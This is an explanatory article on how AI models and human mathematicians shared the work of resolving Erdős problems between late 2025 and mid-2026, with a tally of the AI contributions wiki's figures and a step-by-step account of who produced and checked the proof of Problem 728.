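# Who Did What When AI Helped Solve Erdős Problems in Early 2026

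## What are the Erdős problems, and why did people try AI on them?

The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed in some 1,500 papers over six decades. Most concern number theory (the study of whole numbers), combinatorics (counting and arranging finite collections) or graph theory (networks of points and links). The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a numbered list of more than a thousand of them at erdosproblems.com. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools helped move about 100 of these from "open" to "solved" between October 2025 and February 2026. People still chose problems, typed prompts, checked answers and searched old journals, and how much they contributed varies a good deal between problems.

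Erdős scattered problems through his papers and letters, often offering to pay a prize for a solution himself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought hard or important. The prizes continued after his death, and the Combinatorics Foundation, a nonprofit, now pays them once a reputable journal has published the solution.

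A problem's wording often gives little clue to its depth. Erdős compared some problems to marshmallows, which give a moment's pleasure, and others to acorns, which can grow into oaks (paraphrased in UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*). Bloom's list has both kinds. Problem 90, the unit distance problem of 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians published papers and partial results on it for decades before an internal OpenAI model refuted the answer Erdős had expected, in May 2026. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered Problem 1089. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) write in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the mathematicians who made the remark seemed unaware that they had resolved an Erdős problem.

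### Bloom's website

Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems for his own use in early 2023 because he struggled to keep track of which ones had solutions and which ones everybody had forgotten. He put a couple of hundred online, using Python code that ChatGPT wrote, and kept adding more. By January 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems, with 483 marked as solved. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure questions and leave a core of hard, interesting ones.

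The list also depends on Bloom's judgment. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom then has to work out the most sensible version. He says in the site's FAQ that he sometimes rewrites a statement into the form he finds clearest, and he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed its content. He doesn't try to include every question Erdős asked. He includes a problem if Erdős put it on a published problem list or offered money for it, but leaves out questions like "can this be improved?" at the end of a long technical lemma. A person or program that solves "an Erdős problem" has therefore solved the version reconstructed by Bloom, often with his correspondents.

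A problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) explains that the label means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Mehtaab Sawhney, a Columbia University mathematician who wrote that part of the paper with Mark Sellke of OpenAI, spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful problem. Only later did he come across a solution, in an old paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", did not identify the problem. Bloom warns visitors to the site not to assume that a problem listed as open is unsolved. In an online discussion with Stephan, Dillies and colleagues (2026), he explained that the site now takes each problem's status from a database that other people can edit,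 while he sets the red or green colour by hand.

From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed status from open to solved, though some of those solutions were years old. Bloom then added a comment thread to every problem, as colleagues had suggested. Readers can also mark a problem as looking tractable or difficult, say they are working on it, or offer to collaborate, as Bloom's entry for Problem 164 shows.

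The threads brought together people who would otherwise have been unlikely to meet. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer-service company and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics. In October 2025 he left the first comment on Problem 1102, which concerns sets of whole numbers with no repeated prime factor, and in early November he posted an argument that he had found without AI. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known mathematician alive, replied the same day that the argument had a flaw, but after a quick exchange van Doorn convinced him that it did not. Other regulars included Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer. Barreto's friend and collaborator Liam Price had left college without a degree.

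### Proofs, models and Lean

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier steps or known results, and one false step invalidates it. A counterexample disproves a conjecture by showing a single case in which it fails. For example, someone might conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. This holds for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

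A large language model is an AI system that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer a written request, or prompt. When asked for a proof, it will usually produce text that reads like one, whether or not the argument is correct. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped organise a test of such models in February 2026, told Scientific American that 90 percent of the time a model would give a solution and sound confident about it.

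One way to check a proof is to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician, or a program, writes out definitions, a statement and a proof. A small trusted program called the kernel then verifies every step. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization. Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate mathematics, but not most research results. A Lean check also covers only the statement that somebody typed in. If that statement differs from the intended one, it is a misformalization, and even a flawless proof of it does not solve the intended problem. Boris Alexeev's December 2025 post *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes a Lean version of Problem 480 that had "m ≠ 0" where its writer meant "n ≠ 0". An AI tool quickly produced a counterexample that depended on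 the error. At that time, about 240 of the problems had a statement in Lean, and 17 had a solution in it.

Most of the people in this story used a few tools. GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.2 are OpenAI language models that anyone can use through ChatGPT. Their Pro versions spend longer on a question before answering. Gemini is Google's family of models, and Deep Think is its slower, more deliberate mode. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, built Aletheia on Deep Think. Aletheia is a research agent that drafts a proof in ordinary language, checks the draft and revises it.

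Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, writes Lean. Its first public version could only prove statements that someone had already formalized, but Harmonic soon added a mode that translates ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs by repeated variation and selection. It does not write proofs, but it is useful for finding constructions and numerical patterns. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that systems of this type work best when the goal is a number that a computer can calculate, because a model proposes candidates and a program scores them.

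### Why these problems suited the models

People tried AI on the Erdős problems partly because it was convenient. Bloom normally includes a problem only if it makes sense on its own, so the whole question fits into a prompt. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 only a link to a problem's page or a screenshot of it. There were also hundreds of open problems in one place. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that the laboratories came to see the repository as a ready-made benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring AI systems.

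The subject matter also helped, because number theory, combinatorics and graph theory have been more accessible to language models than other parts of mathematics. Quanta Magazine gives this as the primary reason for the models' success. Alexeev gives more credit to the community, which had already collected the problems in words and partly in Lean, and was keen to discuss any attempt.

Many of the problems had received little attention. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed that a solution to one of the more obscure problems often goes unnoticed, because it is rarely worth sending to a journal and later papers rarely cite it. Experts had little reason to spend a week on such a question, but a model costs little to try and can work on several problems overnight. Feng and colleagues thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions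 their system answered, but added that experts have limited time.

Neglect is probably the most important of these explanations. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of the problems solved by AI had been forgotten until the website popularised them, and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Their results also provide a rough test of this explanation. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, and most had received a great deal of attention from mathematicians. These problems have the same kind of statement as the ones AI had solved and come largely from the same fields, yet with a budget of $300 a problem, four of five AI models solved none of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent. A short statement about whole numbers was evidently not enough to make a problem easy for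 AI. The comparison is imperfect, though, because these problems were left over after months of attempts with AI, and the test accepted only proofs in Lean, which can be much more laborious than proofs in prose.

Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people had already put into them. That variation appealed to hobbyists and students, because some of the 700 open problems were likely to be within reach and nobody knew which.

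### The parts of the work

"AI solved an Erdős problem" can describe very different divisions of labour. It helps to separate the tasks that lie between an entry on Bloom's site and a result with somebody's name on it:

- Choosing the problem: a person picks one that looks promising, or a team runs a system on the whole list.
- Fixing the statement: someone decides what Erdős meant. Problem 124, as Erdős restated it shortly before his death, has a simple solution that he had probably overlooked; an earlier version appears to be still open.
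- Prompting: someone words the request and decides what to ask next. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem sound easier than it was.
- Finding the idea: a model, a person or a forgotten paper supplies the construction or the step on which the proof turns.
- Checking the proof: a mathematician reads it, a second model looks for errors, or Lean verifies a formal version.
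- Searching the literature: someone finds out whether the result is new. Feng and colleagues found this harder than checking correctness.
- Writing up: someone turns the raw output into an account that other people can follow.
- Claiming credit: someone announces the result, signs it and answers for its mistakes.

A solution counts as autonomous if its mathematical ideas came from AI, even if people did everything else on the list. Tao started the AI contributions wiki, a public page that records what AI tools did on each problem.

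### Timeline, October 2025 to February 2026

- October 2025: Sawhney asks ChatGPT about Problem 339 and gets a reference to a published solution; he and Sellke then find nine more.
- 20 November 2025: Bubeck and colleagues report these finds, and a new solution of Problem 848 that combines an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from commenters on the site.
- Late November 2025: Alexeev leaves Aristotle running overnight and wakes to a Lean proof of Problem 124 as then stated.
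- 2–9 December 2025: Google DeepMind runs Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open.
- 25 December 2025: Barreto posts an AI proof for Problem 333; hours later another user points to a solution that Erdős had published in 1977.
- 4 January 2026: Barreto and Price have a solution of Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which Tao soon describes as a milestone.
- End of January 2026: Feng and colleagues report on 13 problems, with five solutions that seem new (later accounts say four) and eight already in the literature.
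- 26 February 2026: the site marks 488 of its 1,179 problems as solved, according to the Rényi Institute's *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026).

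## How many problems did AI help to resolve, and what kind of help was it?

Scientific American reported on 12 February 2026 that AI had helped to resolve about 100 Erdős problems, and credited the figure to the AI contributions wiki. Most of the help was literature search, in which a model found an old solution that people had overlooked, as in Sawhney's first find. In many other cases a model combined existing theorems into a new or better solution, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In "at least two cases" a model produced an original, valid proof of a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

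The figure therefore reflects how well models find old papers more than how well they prove theorems. The next morning, Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported the figure to its newsletter readers. The item mentioned the literature searches and the two new proofs, but anyone who read only the headline would have seen a much bigger claim.

### Checking the figure against the site's records

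The site's public database allows a rough check. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, compared saved copies of the database and counted the problems whose status changed to "resolved" each month. His count includes all solutions, with or without AI.

| Month | Listed problems that changed to resolved | Problems that joined the list already resolved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 | 7 |
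| November 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 21 | 9 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 24 |

Only 88 listed problems changed to resolved in those five months, with or without AI's help. So AI can't have helped move about 100 problems from open to solved unless the database is missing a lot. It may be missing a few, since Willems's figures imply about 480 resolved problems at the end of February, while the site showed 488 on the 26th.

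Scientific American gave no breakdown, so we can only guess at the reason for the gap. The count may have included partial results, which the wiki also lists. Sawhney and Sellke alone had found partial solutions to 11 problems besides their ten full ones. The count may also have included problems that were already solved when they joined the list. The number of solved problems on the site grew by 105 over the five months, but that includes the 24 late arrivals in the table, and people solved some of the others without AI. "About 100" is probably best read as a rough count of problems on which the wiki recorded some AI help.

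Tao (2026) gave a smaller number on 11 February, the day before the article appeared. He wrote that the site had marked nearly 50 more problems as solved in about two months, after receiving a large number of solutions from people, AI and the two together. Some of the submissions were wrong and others resembled existing solutions, but many held up. Willems's counts for December and January add up to 49, so Tao's figure looks sound, but it doesn't separate out AI's share.

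Quanta Magazine counted 111 changes between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. The average for October to February was nearly 18, roughly triple the earlier rate. But AI wasn't the only thing that had changed. Bloom's comment threads had opened just before the rise, and they brought in people who solved problems without AI. Both periods also include old solutions that somebody rediscovered.

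Adding these figures together would be a mistake. Tao's two months fall inside Scientific American's four and a half, so a sum would count some problems twice, such as Problem 728. Tao also included solutions by people working alone, which Scientific American's figure leaves out. Quanta's 111 belong to an earlier period, when hardly anyone was using AI on the list, and are useful only as a baseline.

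### Why submissions stopped in February

Tao's post was mainly about a lull in submissions, which had dropped to nearly zero in the week before he wrote. He thought three things might have contributed: media interest had faded, AI users had already solved the obscure problems that current tools could handle, and a new contest called First Proof was absorbing everyone's attention. First Proof gave AI users about a week to prove ten results that mathematicians had proved but not yet published.

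The contest looks like a minor cause because the monthly count rose in April, well after the contest ended on 13 February. Willems recorded 8 changes to "resolved" in March, 22 in April and 19 in May.

The tools of early February may have run out of easy problems, with the recovery coming when stronger models arrived in the spring. Publicity may also have played a part. Tao associated a new surge with both the release of GPT-5.5 and the much-publicised solution of Problem 1196, which came too close together to separate their effects. Nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions were then awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time, so the number of claims became a poor guide to the number of solutions.

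### How the wiki sorts the help

*AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), an unsigned set of slides, describes how the wiki sorted AI help in June 2026. One group of categories covered help with the mathematics itself, and another covered supporting work such as literature search and formalization. A status label separated full solutions from partial results, unconfirmed candidates, incorrect proofs and arguments with major gaps.

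Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its authors, counted the entries. When they opened the page on 4 September 2026, it carried a notice that nobody was updating it any more and that its latest data dated from 30 June. These were the totals:

| Category | Meaning | Problems | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Human involvement "non-significant"; no comparable earlier result known | 57 | 61 |
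| AI alongside literature | Human involvement "non-significant"; comparable earlier result found afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | Human involvement "non-significant"; comparable earlier result known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Human involvement "significant"; earlier results may or may not exist | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | AI helped look for earlier or related results | 77 | 84 |
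| Formalization | A formal version of a listed proof or result | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | AI helped with the wording or explanation | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | AI helped with calculations | 3 | 3 |

The "problems" column counts each problem once within a category, and the "records" column counts every row of the wiki's tables. If two people separately used AI to solve the same problem, that could add one problem and two records. A problem can also appear in several categories, so the columns have no meaningful total. For example, a problem with a standalone AI proof that someone later wrote in Lean would belong under both "AI standalone" and "Formalization".

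Jiang and colleagues took the label "significant" from the wiki and set no threshold of their own, so it depends on the judgment of whoever edited the entry. People may still have been involved where the label is "non-significant".

Some of the cases from late 2025 are easy to classify. Sawhney's find for Problem 339 was a literature search. Problem 848, where GPT-5 supplied one idea and commenters on the site supplied others, fits human–AI collaboration. Problem 397 is harder. Google DeepMind's Aletheia found a simple counterexample in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle later produced the same one independently. This looked like a standalone AI solution to an open problem until the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as both Feng and colleagues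 and Liu report. Under the wiki's definitions, the problem now belongs in "AI alongside literature", although what the models did is unchanged.

The two categories also can't show whether a model derived a solution or reproduced it from its training data. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for four such problems, including 397, and found no sign that it had copied the published solution. They couldn't rule out that it had learned the idea in training, perhaps through an intermediate source, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

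By the end of June 2026, the wiki had 256 records in the four categories where AI contributed to an argument. The largest category was collaboration, which requires significant human involvement and held 132 records, a little over half. Literature search accounted for only 84 records, so Scientific American's description of the help as mostly literature search no longer fitted the wiki. The comparison is loose, because Jiang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the page on one date and don't track growth over time.

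### What the counts leave out

A row on the wiki isn't necessarily a solved problem. From September 2025 to the end of June 2026, Willems counted 146 changes of status to "resolved", with or without AI, far fewer than the 256 rows in those four categories. Many of the rows must therefore be partial results, failed or unconfirmed proofs, repeat solutions, or work on problems that already had a solution.

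The number of unresolved problems on the site is also a poor measure of progress. Between September 2025 and 17 October 2026, 177 listed problems changed to resolved, but the number of unresolved ones rose from 640 to 645 because the list grew by 229.

The wiki includes warnings about this sort of counting, which The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarised in January. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and if one was open for fifty years before AI solved it, people hadn't necessarily spent those years trying to solve it. An AI solution may also turn out to repeat a published one. According to the slides from June, the page states that it isn't a benchmark for reasons like these.

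The wiki also warns about unreported failures. Tao (2026) explained in a post of 17 January that a person or company whose tool makes no progress on a problem has little reason to announce it, and that such an announcement would be less likely to spread online. He recommended a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that recorded failures as well as successes. He put the true success rate at one or two percent, which would still mean about six to twelve solutions, since more than 600 problems were open.

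Failed attempts also take up people's time. Feng and colleagues note that the case for AI speeding up mathematics usually rests on examples where it was faster than a person would have been. Those examples, like a list of contributions, leave out the hours mathematicians spend checking wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors and searching old journals to see whether a correct proof is new.

### How many of the solutions were new?

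Far fewer than 100 new solutions came mainly from AI. On 5 February 2026, Feng and colleagues listed all the cases they knew of in which a language model, working autonomously, had been the first to answer an Erdős problem. The list had full solutions to eight problems (205, 281, 401, 543, 652, 728, 729 and 1051) and partial solutions to two (654 and 1040).

Even that list is generous. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. Problem 281 already had a solution in the literature, though the AI proof is different. Barreto, who co-wrote the paper and was partly responsible for the results on Problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, stresses that those arguments closely follow earlier human ones. That leaves Problems 543 and 1051. This count matches the "at least two cases" in Scientific American, but the magazine didn't name its cases, so the match may be a coincidence.

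Estimates of how many solutions were new also tended to fall as people read more of the literature. Feng and colleagues at one point thought that Aletheia had found nine new solutions of its own. They lowered that number while searching the literature, again after showing the results privately to outside experts, and again after publication, to four. Each reduction was due to questions about earlier work, not mathematical errors.

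They find it plausible that the remaining AI solutions are not new either, and that people discovered all of them years ago but never bothered to publish them. In their experience, a human mathematician's result very rarely turns out to be redundant in this way. Nobody can check their guess, but it fits the way their own count changed, and it is a good reason to treat any figure for new solutions as an upper limit.

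### Tao's spectrum

By mid-January 2026 there were enough examples for Tao to describe a pattern. The more of the work AI did, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. He arranged the recent cases along a spectrum:

1. AI works alone and finds a short solution that mostly follows a standard technique. In many of these cases somebody then found a very similar result in the literature.
2. AI modifies an existing solution, whether by a person or by another AI. It might turn a partial solution into a full one or improve the numbers in a bound.
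3. People and AI tools work together at length, and the tools supply crucial calculations or prove key steps. The results are new and moderately complicated.
4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means, and use AI for secondary tasks such as code, numerical work, references and pictures.

Evidence from the same weeks supports him. The experts who worked with Feng and colleagues judged that none of Aletheia's four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. In the most interesting case, Problem 1051, Aletheia answered the original question, but a research paper came only after mathematicians worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to generalise the result. In February, Scientific American wrote that no model had yet contributed a proof that would have caused a stir if a person had found it.

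The reason for this pattern is less clear. According to The Decoder, Tao put it down partly to a selection effect. An automated system can work through hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions, so people use it on those. Selection could also affect which problems people work on with a model. If the model solves the easy ones without help, the ones left for people to work on with it are harder, and human involvement would go with difficulty even where the human contributed little. The spectrum described well who was solving what in January, but we can't tell from it how much people mattered in the difficult cases.

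In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro supplied the key idea for Problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had complained in February that corners of the internet were vastly overhyping each new result. He told Nature that this one was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Terence Tao saw an implicit link between whole numbers and probability in the result.

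OpenAI's counterexample for Problem 90, the unit distance problem, followed a month later. The model used tools from a distant branch of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. The idea that settled the question came from the model, though people improved on the result substantially within weeks. This departed from the January pattern, under which a result of that importance should have needed a great deal of human work.

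Adamczewski and Bloom name two more AI solutions of this kind, to Problems 146 and 183. Both problems were famous in their fields, and many papers had been written about them. Such solutions are still exceptions, though it is uncertain how long that will last. In August 2026, Bloom picked out 68 difficult problems. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the test based on them, has since listed 17 as solved. Its list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so we can't tell from it how many the models solved.

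## Who did what in the solution of Problem 728?

Problem 728 asks when one product of factorials divides another. Barreto and Price obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and the regulars on Bloom's site came to accept 728 as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully solved on its own. Less than two weeks earlier, Barreto and Price had made the same claim about a different problem, but it held up for only a few hours.

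### The Christmas claim on Problem 333

Barreto posted the AI proof for Problem 333 on Christmas morning. He wrote that, as far as he and Price knew, this was the first time a language model had "fully autonomously" resolved an Erdős problem that people had not already resolved. Quanta Magazine reports that after another user pointed to Erdős's 1977 paper, Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. He wrote that he had "fallen for this twice now" and found it gut-wrenching.

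Problem 333 asks whether every set A of whole numbers with density zero has a sparse "basis" B. Density zero means that the share of the numbers up to N that belong to A shrinks towards zero as N grows. B is a basis if every member of A is the sum of two members of B, and it is sparse if the number of its members up to N, divided by √N, also shrinks towards zero.

Erdős and Newman (1977) had settled the matter by counting in *Bases for Sets of Integers*. A set B with m members produces at most m² sums, so it can be a basis for only a limited number of sets A. There are far more sets A than the small Bs can cover. One of their theorems implies that if you pick about √N × log N numbers at random from those up to N, a basis for them will usually need more than √N/2 members. For N = 1,000,000, that means about 13,800 numbers, or 1.4 percent of the range, and a basis with more than 500 members.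 Joining such sets at larger and larger scales gives an infinite set of density zero with no economical basis, so the answer to Problem 333 is no.

A search for the problem's wording could easily have missed this, because the theorem is about finite sets and doesn't mention density. According to a mid-January copy of Bloom's entry in Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #333*, the theorem already implies a negative answer, but Erdős and his co-author Ronald Graham apparently overlooked this.

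### What Problem 728 asks

The question comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. This is the repaired version, which Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* also states in Lean:

Let ε be a sufficiently small positive number, and let C₁ and C₂ be constants with 0 < C₁ < C₂. Are there whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

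and C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n?

The exclamation mark stands for the factorial, so 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. "Divides" means the division leaves no remainder. The natural logarithm, log n, grows very slowly, from about 4.6 at n = 100 to about 13.8 at n = 1,000,000. The condition with ε stops a or b from being tiny compared with n. Sothanaphan and others use "the gap" for a + b − n, the amount by which a and b together exceed n.

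If n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, the gap is 2. Then 7! × 5! is 604,800 and 10! × 2! is 7,257,600, which is exactly 12 times larger, so the condition holds. If n = 8, a = 6 and b = 4, the gap is also 2, but 6! × 4! is 17,280 and 8! × 2! is 80,640. The ratio is 4⅔, so the condition fails. The question in Problem 728 is whether the condition can still hold when the gap has to grow at least as fast as log n.

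The logarithm comes from an older problem. Sothanaphan (2026) explains in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that in 1968 Erdős considered the stricter requirement that a! b! divide n! alone, and proved that the gap can then be at most a constant times log n. Problem 728 requires a! b! to divide n! times the factorial of the gap. This is easier to satisfy, so a larger gap might be possible.

The original wording was flawed because it set a minimum for the gap a + b − n but no maximum, which allowed trivial answers. If a = n, the gap is b, both sides of the condition equal n! b!, and divisibility holds for any b. For example, n = a = 100 and b = 50 give a gap of 50, far more than log 100. The upper limit C₂ log n removes these answers once n is large, because b must be larger than εn, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. Sothanaphan's theorem also excludes them by keeping a and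 b below (1 − ε)n.

Tao blamed Erdős for the faulty wording and credited the site's community, without naming anyone, with reconstructing the problem "in the intended spirit" only in the previous few months. So although the question had been in print for fifty years, hardly anyone could have tried the version that the AI solved. Tao thought this helped to explain why the literature contained no answer.

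### From the first proof to the accepted one

On 4 January, Barreto announced that he had a proof in Lean. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and Aristotle had turned it into a formal proof. According to The Decoder, the argument contained minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically. Quanta Magazine credits both Barreto and Price with getting the solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, but Sothanaphan names only Barreto as the person operating the system.

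The statement on Bloom's site was still vague at this point. Barreto's proof settled one version of the problem, but the other participants weren't sure that Erdős had meant that version, and Lean could not settle that question. After discussing it, they agreed to treat the proof as a partial result. Sothanaphan doesn't say exactly how the two versions differed.

On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to cover the version the participants had settled on. The model replied that it could. Barreto ran Aristotle on the new response, and on 6 January he had a second formal proof.

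People on the thread then mistakenly believed that the new output built on a person's mathematical observation, which would have made the result a collaboration. Barreto replied that he hadn't given the model any such observation. Tao vouched for this, and Sothanaphan says that Tao's support helped cement the consensus. The paper doesn't include Tao's reasons, so the evidence in this account is mainly Barreto's word about what he typed. Tao's public description was a little more cautious than the consensus. He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt.

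After Problem 333, the worry was that somebody had already published the answer to Problem 728. A participant with the username KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and this time found none. KoishiChan did find similar results with similar proofs.

Also on 6 January, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to simplify the new formal proof. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn the simplified version into readable mathematics. His paper states that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and ½, there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) that meet the divisibility condition, with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and the gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. According to Google DeepMind's page, this "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

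### How the proof works

The human-readable proof is Sothanaphan's account of Alexeev's simplified Lean file. It shows what the AI tools achieved together, but not which steps were already in GPT-5.2 Pro's prose and which Aristotle added or changed.

**Reducing three unknowns to two.** The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The gap is then exactly k, and both a and b are close to half of n. After cancelling factorials, the condition becomes a statement about binomial coefficients, where "x choose y" is the number of ways to pick y objects out of x:

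(m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m).

The successful example above has m = 5 and k = 2. Here 7 choose 2 is 21 and 10 choose 5 is 252, or 12 × 21. The failed example has m = 4, which gives 15 and 70, and 15 does not divide 70.

Divisibility can be checked one prime at a time, because a number divides another if no prime occurs more often in its factorization than in the other's. For the right-hand side, by a classical theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times a prime p occurs in (2m choose m) is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carry. So 3 divides 15 but not 70, which is why n = 8 failed. The number 5 is written 12 in base 3, and 12 + 12 = 101 involves two carries, so 252 is a multiple of 9.

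**Cancelling most of the left-hand side.** The number (m + k choose k) is the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divided by k!. Any k consecutive numbers contain about as many multiples of p, of p² and so on as the numbers from 1 to k do, so dividing by k! removes nearly all the factors of p. At most, as many remain as there are in whichever of m + 1, …, m + k has the most. The proof now only needs an m for which doubling m in base p produces at least that many carries, for every prime p.

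For primes p larger than 2k, this happens automatically. Suppose one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is a multiple of p^J. Then m is at most k below that multiple, and k is less than p/2, so the last J digits of m in base p are all larger than p/2. Doubling m produces a carry at each of these digits, which gives the J carries needed. In the example with m = 5 and k = 2, the prime 7 divides m + 2. In base 7, 5 is a single digit larger than 3.5, so doubling it produces the one carry required.

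For small primes p, those up to 2k, the proof looks for a suitable m between some large number M and 2M. If you pick m at random from this range, its digits in base p, apart from the leading ones, behave almost like rolls of a fair p-sided die. Each digit has at least a one-in-three chance of being large enough to force a carry, so a typical m has many carries, at least on the order of log M / log log M. The highest power of p that divides one of the k numbers after m usually has an exponent at most on the order of log log M, which is far smaller than the number of carries.

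A particular m can still fail if it has unusually few large digits in some base, or if one of the numbers just after it is divisible by an unusually high power of some prime. A Chernoff bound, a standard estimate of how rarely a long run of random trials strays far from its average, shows that the first kind of failure is rare. Simple counting shows that the second is rare too. Once M is large enough, the failures for all primes up to 2k add up to less than the number of candidates, so at least one m works for every prime. Sothanaphan calls such numbers "carry-rich but spike-free".

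The last step is to choose a constant c between C₁ and C₂ and set the gap k to c log M, rounded down. Since n = 2m lies between 2M and 4M, log n is almost the same as log M, so the gap falls in the required window. Repeating this with ever larger M proves that infinitely many solutions exist, but it doesn't construct any of them.

These tools were already known. The AI contributed by choosing a substitution that made them applicable and by combining the cancellation by k! with a count of random digits.

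Part of the answer was already available. Sothanaphan notes that the published solutions to Erdős's 1968 problem show that, for a small enough constant C and k = C log m, rounded down, the product (m + 1)…(m + k) divides (2m choose m) for almost all m. Since (m + k choose k) divides that product, Problem 728 follows immediately when C₁ and C₂ are small. The AI proof was needed for larger constants, where Erdős's bound rules out divisibility into n! alone, so the argument has to use the extra factorial.

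Tao observed that the same method also works for larger gaps than the problem asked for, up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n.

### Pomerance's earlier method

The closest earlier work was by Carl Pomerance, a number theorist at Dartmouth College. In a 2015 article he proved that for each fixed k, the number m + k divides (2m choose m) for almost all m. He too used Kummer's theorem and the idea that digits behave as if they were random. Sothanaphan notes that the AI proof differs in letting k grow with n and in having a binomial coefficient as the divisor instead of a single number.

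Participants on the site asked Pomerance about the proof. On 11 January he replied that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his 2015 argument and adding one lemma. The lemma was identical to the cancellation step in the AI proof.

In *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, a five-page note dated 27 January, Pomerance (2026) proved that for almost all m, (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m) for every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)). If m has 44 digits, log m is about 100 and the bound on k is roughly 2,980. Setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k then solves Problem 728 for any choice of constants. This result is stronger than Sothanaphan's main theorem, which needs only one suitable m in each range.

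This weakens the case for calling the AI proof original. Pomerance's note shows that an expert could solve the problem with a method that had been in print for a decade. But he wrote the note after the AI proof had appeared and people had asked him about it, so it doesn't show that he would have reached the result unprompted. It remains unclear whether GPT-5.2 Pro picked up the method from Pomerance's article during training or put it together from more general knowledge.

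AI solved Problem 729 on 10 January and Problem 401 on 11 January, and participants then noticed that modified versions of the proof for 728 would solve both. Problem 729 drops the extra factorial but allows divisibility to fail at small primes, and Problem 401 is a more precise version of 729. Sothanaphan derived all three results from one general theorem. They make up three of the eight full solutions that Feng and colleagues listed in February. Because all three can come from a single argument, they are weaker evidence of AI's range than three unrelated proofs would be.

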